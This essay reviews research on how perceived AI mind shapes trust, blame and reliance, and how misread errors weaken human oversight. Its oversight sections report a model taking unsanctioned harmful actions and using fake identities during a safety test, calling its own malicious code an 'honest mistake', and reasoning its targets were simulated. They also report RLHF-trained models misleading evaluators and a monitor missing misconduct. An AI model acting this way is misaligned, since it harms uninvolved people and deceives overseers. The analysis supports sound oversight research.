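This seems to conflict with the result for robots described as having agency, but the humanlike design did not raise ratings of the chatbot's intelligence or competence. If trust depends on those judgments, a friendlier manner that doesn't change them shouldn't change trust either. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest much the same explanation. The average may also hide differences between countries. Some humanlike versions raised stated trust in Brazil and lowered it in Japan, though only about 100 people per country saw each version.

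More perceived mind can even go with less trust. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that a video presenting language models as companions raised ratings of the models' mental capacities. Participants who watched it rated their trust in the models' output at 4.31 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.77 among those who watched a video presenting the models as tools. The tool video did not raise perceived mind, but it explained what the models are good for, which is probably more relevant to whether someone should trust their output.

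### Apologies, denials and promises

After an error, perceived experience may matter more. In *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023), 400 people worked with a robot in a virtual warehouse. The robot picked ten boxes, and the participant checked each serial number. It made no mistakes for 80 people, but for the rest it picked the wrong box three times, and after each mistake it apologized, denied fault, promised to do better or said nothing.

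Participants rated the robot's agency and experience before this task but after a short training round that showed them one correct box and one wrong one. They also rated their trust before and after each mistake. The table shows how much the change in trust differed with each extra point of perceived experience. A positive number means trust held up better among people who saw more feeling in the robot.

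| Robot's response to the mistake | Difference per point of perceived experience |
| --- | --- |
| Apology | 0.44 |
| Denial | 0.32 |
| Nothing | 0.15 |
| Promise | −0.01 |

Only the first two were statistically distinguishable from zero. Esterwood and Robert attribute this to sincerity, since "I'm sorry" means little from something that can't feel sorry. They had also expected repairs, especially promises, to work better on people who saw more agency in the robot, because a promise requires an intention, but they found no such effect.

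The researchers assigned the robot's responses at random but did not manipulate how much mind participants saw in it, so people who see feelings in robots might just be more forgiving. That can't fully explain the result for apologies, because perceived experience made significantly more difference when the robot apologized than when it stayed silent. The same comparison was not significant for denials, so the evidence that their effect depends on perceived experience is weaker. Even for apologies, something else about the participants who saw feelings in the robot, such as the value they place on good manners, could be responsible.

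These results may be compatible with those of the money games. People may look for agency when deciding whether a partner can do what they need, and for experience when deciding whether to accept its apology. Better work can't explain why people accepted the apology, since the robot kept making mistakes.

### Blame for minor errors and serious harm

Blame and distrust don't always go together. A driver can blame a friend for a wrong turn and still let him navigate. Studies also seem to conflict on whether people blame a machine less when it is humanlike.

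*Artificial Normality* (Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which minor errors seemed more normal when a chatbot seemed more human, since people expect humans to make mistakes. When errors seemed more normal, users looked less for their cause and stayed more satisfied with the service. This counts against the idea that a machine loses goodwill by seeming to have more of a mind, but the finding concerns satisfaction rather than trust, and a satisfied user may still check the chatbot's next answer.

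After serious harm, though, people seem to judge a brand less harshly when they see less mind in its algorithm. *When Algorithms Fail* (2021) predicted that people would judge a brand less harshly when an algorithm caused harm than when a person did, because they see less agency in an algorithm and so hold it less responsible. The American Marketing Association's summary for marketers, *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021), reports that perceived agency and responsibility helped explain people's responses. People also judged the brand more harshly when the algorithm seemed more human.

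In the first study of *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo asked 180 people to read about moral failures involving AI, such as photo software labeling Black people as gorillas, and then divide responsibility among the AI, its programmers, the company and the government. Each additional point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale was associated with about 4 percentage points more responsibility assigned to the AI.

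Joo then manipulated perceived mind. In one experiment, the AI had put high-status people first in line for vaccines, and some participants read that it was a tall 30-year-old man with a dog and a favorite film. This raised its average mind rating from 2.31 to 3.03. Across this experiment and another, Joo found that giving an AI more apparent mind increased blame. But the manipulation wasn't specific to mind, because a dog and a favorite film change more than an AI's apparent ability to think and feel.

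The severity of the error could explain much of the disagreement. "To err is human" is a better excuse for a misunderstood question than for a discriminatory vaccine list. But a humanlike manner can also reduce trust when the mistakes are ordinary. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* describes an experiment by Lucas and colleagues in which people trusted an error-prone robot less if it had first made friendly conversation with them. The proposed reason is that the conversation raised their expectations.

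It also matters whether people know who caused the failure. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023), 48 Japanese participants played a ten-round money game with a human, a robot and a computer. In each round, both players chose to ask for more or give way. If only one asked for more, that player got 100 yen and the other got 20. If both asked for more, each lost 10 yen, and if both gave way, neither got anything.

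Every partner asked for more in six rounds, in random order. A participant who always did the same would have earned

4 × 100 − 6 × 10 = 340 yen

The researchers had told participants that the average was 500 yen, so that they would think they had done badly without knowing whose fault it was. Participants whose ratings of the human partner's agency dropped more during the game blamed that partner more for causing the low earnings (r = −0.36). For the robot, the change in perceived agency wasn't linked to blame, but participants who saw more agency in it afterward blamed it less for causing the low earnings (r = −0.40), and those who saw more experience in it held it more responsible (r = 0.34). The researchers found no reliable links for the computer.

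These are all correlations, and the causation could run the other way. Someone who blamed themselves for playing badly might have concluded that the robot had played well. Still, the results suggest why agency can both increase and reduce blame. Agency makes an AI seem responsible when it has clearly done something wrong, but too competent to be the likely culprit when nobody knows who made the mistake.

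### From an error to perceived mind to reliance

Gong, Li and Zhang (2025), in *The impact of intelligent robot service failures on customer responses*, propose that a technical fault makes a robot seem less able to solve problems and adapt, which lowers its perceived agency and leads customers to respond less favorably. Their paper reviews earlier work and doesn't test this. None of the studies here shows that an error changes perceived mind and that this change then alters reliance. In Kawai and colleagues' game, average ratings of agency and experience didn't change significantly after the disappointing result, though participants had no clear error to react to.

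A follow-up experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closest, because it contains all three parts. They assigned 604 people to watch the machine, tool or companion video, or no video. Participants then answered eight obscure factual questions with help from Theta, a fictitious language model. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, in every combination. A self-contradictory answer might state that divers can visit a sunken city and then that the authorities have banned diving there. Participants were randomly assigned to rate the mental capacities of language models before or after this task.

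Working with Theta lowered ratings of cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering, in two of the four groups. Ratings fell from 5.83 to 5.41 out of 7 after the companion video and from 5.33 to 4.79 after the tool video. Working with Theta had no significant effect on these ratings across all four groups combined, or on ratings of emotional capacities. The experiment can't separate the effect of Theta's errors from the effect of using it, because everyone who used Theta saw both good and bad answers, and no group saw only correct, consistent ones.

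Reliance barely differed between the videos. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 77 percent of the time after the companion video and 74 to 76 percent of the time in the other groups. This result can't rule out an effect of perceived mind on reliance, because the companion video changes perceived mind only slightly. In the first experiment, it raised cognitive ratings by about half a point out of 7, or roughly 9 points on a scale from 1 to 100. If the association that Colombatto and colleagues found were causal and held for this task, this change would raise reliance by about 3 percentage points, too little for this experiment to detect reliably.

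Inconsistency had a much larger effect. Participants agreed with Theta 85 percent of the time when its answer was consistent and 62 percent when it contradicted itself. After the machine video, which explained how language models produce text, agreement with contradictory answers was only 57 percent. The video seems to have made people more careful without making them see less mind in language models. In the first experiment, people who watched it saw no less mind in the models than people who watched the tool video or no video.

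## How misread errors weaken human oversight

Human oversight is the work of checking, testing, correcting and restricting AI systems. Overseers include evaluators who look for dangerous abilities in new models, engineers who review AI-written code, and contractors who rate answers for training. An evaluator who misjudges a model can lead a company to release it with the wrong safeguards, whereas a chatbot user's misjudgment mostly harms that user.

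Overseers can take a foolish error as proof that a system is too limited to need close watching. They can also overlook well-written errors and trust the system more than its performance warrants.

### Hofstadter's verdict on GPT-3

*Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, published in 2022, is one of the best-known dismissals of machine consciousness. In it, Hofstadter describes absurd questions that he and a colleague put to GPT-3, then a leading language model. Asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, it answered toast and fruit. It also gave a record time for walking across the English Channel and answered that a violin would break into four parts if a jelly bean fell on it.

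He called these answers "cluelessly clueless" because, in his view, GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. He concluded that its prose came from a vast amount of absorbed text, with no concepts behind it. He had earlier made a similar point about the sphexish wasp, whose behavior looks intelligent until someone moves the cricket. He also thought most users missed the problem because they asked easy questions whose answers were already in print. He worried that people trusted GPT-3 too much and recommended testing it more skeptically.

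The test had a flaw, though. Most written questions are sensible, so a model trained to continue text will tend to follow a question with an answer. It may therefore answer a nonsensical question that it could have identified as nonsense under other instructions. When critics told GPT-3 that it could reply "yo be real" to nonsensical questions, it began to do so.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis tried more questions with this kind of prompt and got mixed results. GPT-3 replied "Yo be real" when he asked for the name of the prophet Amos's pet lobster, and it correctly denied that Lady Gaga owns Radio City Music Hall. But it replied "I don't know" when he asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, or whether a person can put a tomato on a driver's license. GPT-3 could evidently tell some nonsense from sense, which the first test hadn't revealed, but it did so poorly.

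Hofstadter had changed his mind by 2023. In an interview with Kim in *Doug Hofstadter*, he rejected the view that everything such systems produce is meaningless. He argued that words have meaning when they track things in the world consistently over a long time, and that the words of current chatbots largely did. He reasoned that meaning implies ideas, and that ideas imply thinking and some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said we don't know where on it we are.

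He was still finding foolish errors, such as a ChatGPT "proof" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, although n = 1 gives 4. In 2022 he had thought such nonsense revealed what lay behind the prose, but now he saw it as an occasional lapse that was becoming rarer. The errors were much the same, but he read them differently because so much more of the surrounding output made sense.

Models that once made up answers about what eggs eat for breakfast have been followed by models that contribute to new mathematics. Models still invent facts, though, and the leading ones still miscounted the steaming mugs in the 2026 test by Kelly and colleagues. Hofstadter was right that GPT-3 often failed to notice its own ignorance. The next systems made him reconsider sooner than he had forecast, though he had asked readers not to hold him to that forecast.

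### Failures on long puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, set off a similar dispute in 2025. The researchers tested models that write out intermediate steps before answering, using puzzles they could make larger, such as the Tower of Hanoi, which takes more moves with each added disk. The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy collapsed to zero. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had not reached their length limit. The researchers took these results as evidence of a basic limit on the models' ability to reason.

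A reply called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that the test demanded a huge amount of writing. The shortest solution for n disks has

2ⁿ − 1 moves

so 10 disks take 1,023 moves and 15 take 32,767, more than some models could fit in an answer. In another puzzle, about getting pairs of people across a river in a small boat, some of the larger versions had no solution, and the models got a failing mark for not finding one.

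Even without a limit on length, a small, constant rate of slips can look like a sudden collapse. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time, and one wrong move spoils the answer. It will solve the puzzle with 7 disks about 88 percent of the time, with 10 disks 36 percent and with 12 disks less than 2 percent, even though its grasp of the puzzle is the same in each case.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let models solve the Tower of Hanoi in smaller stages, but the models still stumbled at around eight disks. The same models easily solved river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when the researchers used only solvable versions. The Tower of Hanoi failure was therefore partly real, while the river-crossing failure came from the test.

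By 2026, models could sustain work on long tasks with many steps. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave eight models simulated cybersecurity challenges at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. In runs that used the whole time allowed, the median length was between 146 and 196 turns, depending on the model. Working through these challenges takes a different skill from listing a thousand moves without a slip, but anyone who had concluded from the puzzles that such models couldn't sustain long work would have been badly prepared for runs this long.

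### Unreliable is not the same as incapable

*Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) cites many failures of this kind to argue more broadly that language models lack robust competence in many language and reasoning tasks, and that high scores on standard tests hide this. In one study it cites, GPT-4 got every question wrong on two of five versions of a task about other people's false beliefs, and nearly every question right on slightly different versions. In another, ChatGPT changed between 20 and 40 percent of its answers when researchers reworded the questions.

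Much of that has held up. Models in 2026 still do worse when they have to get every variant of a question right. But a system that lacks robust competence may still succeed some of the time, and how much that matters depends on the overseer's job. Someone deciding whether to let a model read invoices needs it to be right nearly always. Someone deciding whether criminals could use it to write a dangerous program has to worry about occasional success, because a criminal can keep trying. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts works is

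1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

Fodor also argues that models often reach good results in ways that people wouldn't. In one study, language models beat human experts at predicting the results of neuroscience studies from their abstracts. In a follow-up, models trained on neuroscience articles with the letters in reverse order did slightly better than models trained on normal text. Fodor reasonably infers that the models weren't using the features a human expert would use. But for an overseer who wants to know what a model can do, the accuracy of its predictions matters more than whether it made them as an expert would.

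### What dismissal does to testing

An overseer who has decided that a system is incapable will probably test it less, and a few tests can easily miss an ability that appears only sometimes. If a model succeeds in 5 percent of attempts, an overseer who tests it ten times has about a 60 percent chance of seeing no success (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Seeing no success would then reinforce the overseer's low opinion of the system.

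She may also stop looking for faults in the test itself. Järviniemi and colleagues measured how often models took harmful actions beyond their task. One of the models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, wrote so much reasoning that 153 of its 200 runs ran out of room before reaching the turn limit. Only 8 of the 800 runs for two later Anthropic models ended this way. The researchers warn that longer runs might have produced a higher rate of harmful actions for Opus 4.8. A less careful evaluator could have attributed the low rate to restraint or incompetence, when it may have been partly due to runs ending early.

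Restraint and incompetence can also be confused in other ways. When three of the models in these tests stopped short of completing a harmful action, they mainly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm it would do. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this may be why the rate of harmful actions rose with ability in some series of models. An overseer who dismisses a clumsy, failed attempt as harmless learns little about what a more capable model will do.

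Cases like these suggest that dismissal leads to weaker testing, but nobody seems to have checked this by showing a ridiculous error to one group of evaluators and not another, then comparing how many tests each group ran.

### Accident, motivated reasoning or dishonesty

Overseers also have to decide what to call an incident, and the name affects how they respond. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions aimed at real people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI found no evidence that anyone came to harm. Over the next three months, the organizations involved described the model's conduct in different ways.

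The first descriptions focused largely on the test. In August, UK AISI's *Incident Report* described "sustained, unsanctioned action" by AI agents and explained that AISI tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off. AISI also accepted that its design choices had partly enabled the behavior, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). In Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic's first statement called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the common failure in this and similar incidents was a lack of monitoring.

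Later descriptions focused more on the model. In September, Anthropic named two problems in earlier incidents with its models, "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) used the fairly neutral phrase "unsanctioned actions" for what it found in nine of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5. But Anthropic also called the model's use of false identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as Bot Mutiny reports. On the same day, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) attributed the conduct partly to failures of alignment, meaning the model did not reliably act as intended or respect its limits. The institute's technical report, by Järviniemi and colleagues, proposed the term "motivated reasoning".

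In this episode, "dishonesty" refers to what the model told other people, while "motivated reasoning" refers to how it reached its own conclusions. Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the people it was acting against were simulated, which would have made its actions acceptable if true. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favored models whose conclusions depend partly on what helps finish the task. That explanation doesn't require the model to feel anything, so an overseer can accept it whatever she thinks about machine experience.

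A more forgiving description is that the model was confused. In August, AISI was unsure how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario. If it was an honest mistake, better information should have corrected it. To check, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the situation in simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the person was real and had no part in the test. With about four of them, Mythos 5 usually said when asked directly that continuing would be harmful and out of bounds. It still continued in every sample, even with all 16. An explicit note telling it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples.

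The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the model made, and all of them supported the conclusion that the person was simulated. For example, the model inferred that the person was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. A model that was merely incoherent should have made some bad arguments for the opposite conclusion.

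The case is limited because it relies heavily on what models write about their own reasoning, and because the researchers had little information about how the companies trained them. But it is strong enough that "the model got confused in a badly designed test" is a poor summary. Someone who accepted that summary would fix the test, as AISI did, but would see no reason to look for the same tendency in other models. AISI looked and found similar problems in models from more than one company.

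XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a human reviewer objected to the model's code, the model itself called the problem an "honest mistake". The experiments with corrected typos found that people tend to warm to a chatbot that admits a mistake, so an overseer needs some way to check a model's apologies as well as its answers.

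Testers can also miss the behavior if they do too few runs. If the 43 runs with Mythos 5 were typical and independent, a tester who did only five would have had a 31 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. The most serious episode happened in one of the 43 runs, and a tester who did ten would miss something that rare about 79 percent of the time.

### Errors that human checkers miss

Overtrust starts from errors that overseers don't see. Two papers from 2024 measured this with people whose task was to check a model's answers.

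In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared older and newer models from three families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. The models did better on questions that people find easy, but even the newer ones made some mistakes on those, so users could not safely stop checking at any level of difficulty. The older models often avoided answering, while the newer ones more often gave plausible wrong answers, which human checkers frequently accepted, including on difficult questions.

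These findings show that it is risky for reviewers to decide what to check by what people find hard. A reviewer who assumes that a model is reliable on tasks people find easy will spend her time on the hard ones and approve the easy ones with little checking.

The models in that paper are now old, but later models also differ from people in what they find difficult. Fodor discusses a set of science questions on which human experts did twice as well as non-experts overall, and four times as well on the hardest part. Language models scored about the same on the hardest part as on the easier part. The miscounted mugs of 2026 are an example of the mismatch on a task that is easy for people.

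The second paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings. Raters can reward only what they believe is correct, so the training rewards convincing wrong answers as well as right ones.

Wen and colleagues had people judge, under a time limit, answers from models before and after this training. The models answered questions about a long passage or wrote short programs. The training made them better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. Evaluators accepted wrong answers more often afterward, by about 24 percentage points for the passage questions and 18 for the programs. On the passage questions, the trained model gave more persuasive support for wrong answers, some of it invented. On the programming task, it wrote code that was harder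 to read and that passed the evaluators' simple tests even when it was wrong.

Training rewarded the models for evaluators' approval, and they became better at getting it, although nobody had told them to deceive anyone. The result comes from small models and hurried evaluators, and people with more time would presumably have caught more errors. Companies have also changed their methods, and much training now rewards answers that a program can check. That helps with code and mathematics but not with essays or legal advice, which a person still has to judge.

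### When another model does the checking

Overseers increasingly have another AI system do the first check, but that system can be just as easy to mislead. Fodor describes a program that gave the same output to every request. Its makers formatted that output to fool automatic graders. A person would have noticed the trick at once, but it fooled even advanced graders, such as GPT-4, about 80 percent of the time.

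A subtler form of the problem appeared in 2026, when Anthropic had a monitor that searched its models' activity for misconduct. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that the monitor would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did in one of the earlier incidents, because the invalid argument the model used to support its actions also made them look justified.

Good results need checking too. Anthropic's newer models took fewer harmful actions in AISI's tests. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognized a test. The newer models did mention more often that they might be in a test. Asking models whether they recognized a test doesn't settle the question. Mythos 5 suggested that its conduct was being tested in only 2 percent of samples while it worked, but gave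 that answer in 45 percent when researchers asked afterward.

### A better system that lets more errors through

A system can make fewer errors than another and still leave more of them undetected. Suppose that reviewers catch 95 percent of crude errors, such as repeated lines and broken sentences, and 30 percent of fluent ones. The first system is wrong 8 percent of the time, and nine in ten of its errors are crude. The second is wrong only 3 percent of the time, but always fluently. For every 10,000 outputs, the reviewers get these results:

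| | First system | Second system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong outputs | 800 | 300 |
| Crude errors caught | 684 of 720 | none to catch |
| Fluent errors caught | 24 of 80 | 90 of 300 |
| Errors left undetected | 92 | 210 |
| Share of all outputs | 0.92% | 2.1% |

The second system is more accurate, but more than twice as many of its errors get past review. The reviewers see only the errors they catch, 708 from the first system and 90 from the second, so the second looks nearly eight times better to them.

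To match the first system after review, the second would need an error rate of about 1.3 percent or less (0.92 / 0.70), or reviewers would need to catch about 69 percent of its errors instead of 30 percent.

They may do the opposite and relax. If they stop checking half of the second system's outputs because it so rarely seems to need correcting, half of its errors pass without review, and the undetected share becomes

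1.5% + (1.5% × 0.70) = 2.55%

In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi makes a related point about an Anthropic model that seemed better behaved than its predecessors. Because the model is more capable, people will probably give it more important work and supervise it less, so its remaining failures can do more damage. This is a prediction, but it follows from how people usually treat a colleague with a good record.

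The example uses invented numbers and treats every error as equally bad. A crude error in a payment system might do more harm than a hundred fluent ones in a newsletter. Catch rates also differ between reviewers and kinds of work, and few organizations know their own. An organization could estimate its rates by planting known errors of both kinds in the material and counting how many its reviewers catch.

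### Overseers and ordinary users

Most of the evidence on how people react to machine errors comes from ordinary users and paid survey participants. The experiments on conversational health advice and wrong answers about films, for instance, didn't test anyone whose job was to check an AI system. The evidence from Zhou and colleagues and from Wen and colleagues is more relevant to oversight, since their participants had to find wrong answers. But they worked on short, low-stakes exercises, and a company's evaluators have more time, better tools and colleagues to consult.

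Professionals may do better because they deliberately look for errors, and some can run a program instead of just reading it. In the AISI incident, an outside developer examined the model's code and warned that it was malicious, and nobody approved it. But that is one case, and looking for malicious code is a different task from spotting what seems like an honest mistake deep in a long report.

Experience with technology may not protect people from judging too quickly. Longoni and colleagues found that people who worked or had trained in technology also expected one algorithm to fail because another had. Safety evaluators may do the same, and they may also assume, as other people do, that what is hard for humans is hard for AI, but both are guesses. Their work might teach them not to make that assumption about difficulty, since they see AI fail at easy things so often.

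### Both mistakes in one person

A team can't always balance dismissive overseers against trusting ones, because the same person can be both too dismissive and too trusting. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) helps show how. It reports results from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which polled 3,500 American adults in three rounds in 2021 and 2023. In the main 2023 survey, people rated AI at 67 out of 100 for thinking analytically and about 37 for having feelings. Nineteen percent said that some existing AI was sentient, and another 39 percent weren't sure.

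From these results, the researchers derived four risks for designers: people may see too much or too little agency in a system, and too much or too little experience. In the survey, they didn't measure the consequences of these mistakes or ask overseers about them, so the examples in the second column are illustrations.

| Risk | What an overseer might do |
| --- | --- |
| Too much agency | Let a system carry out a complex check that it can't do properly |
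| Too little agency | Leave a system unrestricted because it seems unable to pursue a goal |
| Too much experience | Stop a necessary stress test because the system's messages sound distressed |
| Too little experience | Dismiss signs of suffering in a system that really can suffer |

An engineer supervising a coding agent might watch it check the same folder forty times, decide that nothing so mindless could do much harm, and give it access to the company's live systems. That afternoon, the agent might send her a clear, well-organized account of the tests it has run, and she might approve the work without rerunning them. She would be judging the agent by how its output looked in both cases, seeing too little agency in it at first and then too much.

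Hofstadter held a more defensible version of both concerns. In the same year he stopped calling such systems hollow, he warned that treating them as perfectly reliable authorities about the world would be a deep mistake (The Decoder, 2023). These positions are consistent because a system can have ideas and still be wrong.

A questionnaire would have trouble detecting the engineer's problem. If she rated her trust in the agent only once, her contempt in the morning and confidence in the afternoon might average out to a moderate rating, and she would look well calibrated.

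## What helps people judge a system by its whole record

Making people more suspicious of an AI system can lead them to reject more right answers than wrong ones. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a user accepts them all. If a warning leads her to reject 10 at random, she will on average reject 2 wrong answers and 8 right ones. To help her, an intervention has to make her better at telling wrong answers from right ones, so researchers need to know both how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

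People can misjudge a system by rejecting its right answers after one foolish mistake, or by accepting its wrong answers because they are fluently written. A measure that corrects one of these misjudgments can make the other worse.

### Reliability task by task

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, uses an economic model to show why an average score is a poor guide to a system with jagged capabilities. In the model, each task is a point on a line. The system has the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers in between, so it is least reliable in the middle of a long gap. The user can't see where the known points are.

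Gans compares this to a bridge whose planks rest on pylons. Half of the spans between pylons are 2 meters long and safe, and the other half are 8 meters long and sag. The average span is 5 meters. But someone who walks across spends only a fifth of the distance on short spans, so the average length of the span under her feet is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Long gaps take up more of the line, so a randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in one. If the known points are placed completely at random, the gap around such a task is on average twice as long as the average gap.

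The bridge example also shows the value of knowing a system's reliability task by task. Suppose crossing each meter earns 6 points minus the length of its span. A user who must cross everything or nothing would average 6 − 6.8 = −0.8 points per meter by crossing, so she should stay off. A user who can see the pylons crosses only the short spans and averages 0.2 × (6 − 2) = 0.8 points per meter of bridge. The bridge is equally strong for both users, but the second can benefit from it because she knows where it is weak.

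Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 meters. Both users now get 2.6 points each, and seeing the pylons gives no advantage because no span is bad enough to avoid. In the full model, some gaps are always long, so the advantage shrinks but never disappears. The walker still spends four fifths of the distance on the longer spans, which may be why surprising failures continue while test scores improve.

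A published score doesn't understate the risk in this way if the test's questions match what users ask, because it already gives the system's large areas of weakness their proper weight. But even an accurate average doesn't show how reliable the system is at a particular user's task. A record broken down by task could therefore help with both misjudgments. It would show that a system that miscounts mugs may still be good at mathematics, and that one that reads invoices well may still miscount pages.

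Drawing up such a record takes a lot of work. Gans shows that users are slow to learn where a system is reliable if tasks differ in many ways or if reliability changes sharply between similar tasks. For example, if a system gets 70 percent of answers right on one kind of task, someone who checks five of those answers has a 17 percent chance of seeing no mistakes (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). With twenty such kinds of task, she would check 100 answers and still, on average, see no mistakes in three or four of the kinds.

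### Telling people about a system's limits

Companies could save users some of this work by describing a system's limits in advance. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this with 418 people in the UK. Each participant looked at 15 pictures of skin lesions, each shown with an AI's melanoma score, a score for how reliable that prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it.

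Before starting, one group saw no example predictions, and three other groups saw either two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture can change the prediction a lot, even though the lesion is the same.

This last group trusted individual predictions more than people who had seen no examples did (about 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.67), although one might expect them to trust the AI less. The extra explanation may have made the AI seem easier to understand, or its makers seem honest. The information about altered pictures may not be the reason, because people who saw one prediction of each kind without that information gave similar ratings.

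It is doubtful that their trust also became more accurate. Ventura and colleagues compared the ratings with six measures of the AI's performance, and the fifth group differed significantly from the group without examples on only three. Nobody had to follow or reject a prediction, so the experiment measured trust but not reliance, and it can't show whether disclosure helps people follow right predictions and reject wrong ones.

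The particular cases people saw explained about 31 percent of the variation in how far their trust was from the AI's performance, while the introduction explained 3 percent. Part of this difference comes from the measure itself, because the AI performed better on some sets of cases than on others. For the trust ratings alone, the cases explained 6.4 percent of the variation and the introduction another 5.4 percent. Participants' trust didn't become more accurate over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because nobody told them which predictions were right.

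### Why a contradiction is useful evidence

A reader who knows nothing about a subject can still notice when two statements contradict each other, and so learn that at least one of them is false without looking anything up.

Repeating a question can also reveal errors. If a model has an 80 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly on each independent attempt, two attempts will agree 68 percent of the time. When they agree, the answer is right 94 percent of the time (0.64 / 0.68). When they disagree, exactly one is right, so a guess between them has a 50 percent chance of being correct. Disagreements therefore show the user which answers to check, but repeating the question won't reveal a mistake the model makes every time, as when a page counter always includes the covers.

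In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied contradictions in an experiment with 308 Americans. Participants answered difficult questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta, which gave either an answer alone or an answer with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One put more than two thirds of South America's population in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants accepted wrong answers 70 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 percent of the time when it was consistent.

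The researchers hadn't planted these contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the others in some other way. Chen and colleagues controlled which answers contained contradictions, so their experiment is better evidence that contradictions reduce reliance. But in that experiment contradictory answers were right as often as consistent ones, so some of the added caution was probably misplaced. Even in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, most people who saw a contradictory explanation still accepted the wrong answer.

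### Showing several answers

An interface could make contradictions easier to find by showing several answers at once. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people at a university either one or ten answers from GPT-4 to the same question. They found no significant effect on trust or on how humanlike the model seemed, but with so few people they could have detected only a large effect.

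Participants' comments suggest why such a display might fail. Some took agreement between answers as confirmation, while one took differing answers about who invented the lightbulb as a sign that the model knew a lot. The majority answer can also be wrong. In a printed example about three women and their siblings, eight of the ten answers begin by naming Keira as the one with an elder brother, although the puzzle states that she is the oldest in her family.

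Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, with 240 people judging the prices of used cars. An AI combined an assessment of each car's photographs with an assessment of its specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, and others also saw the two assessments. The researchers chose cars so that the combined advice was right 75 percent of the time, whether or not the two assessments agreed.

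The table shows how often people accepted right and wrong answers without each addition and with it.

| Addition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation (Kim and colleagues) | 67.2% → 78.2% | 78.2% → 82.8% |
| Links to sources (Kim and colleagues) | 67.2% → 73.4% | 78.2% → 68.2% |
| Two assessments that agreed (Mishra and colleagues) | 70.8% → 80.0% | 62.5% → 75.0% |
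| Two assessments that conflicted (Mishra and colleagues) | 68.8% → 69.4% | 53.8% → 53.3% |

Only the links improved both figures. People took agreement between the two assessments as confirmation, even though both came from the same model, but they did nothing different when the assessments conflicted. This may be because readers can see what is wrong when a population figure contradicts an answer, but can't tell which of two conflicting opinions about a car is mistaken. Mishra and colleagues suggest displaying the assessments only when they conflict and telling users what the conflict means for the system's reliability.

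When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised the average time people spent on the question from 53 to 83 seconds. Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. Similarly, the optional verification button in Liao and Sundar's health experiment lowered trust only among people who clicked it.

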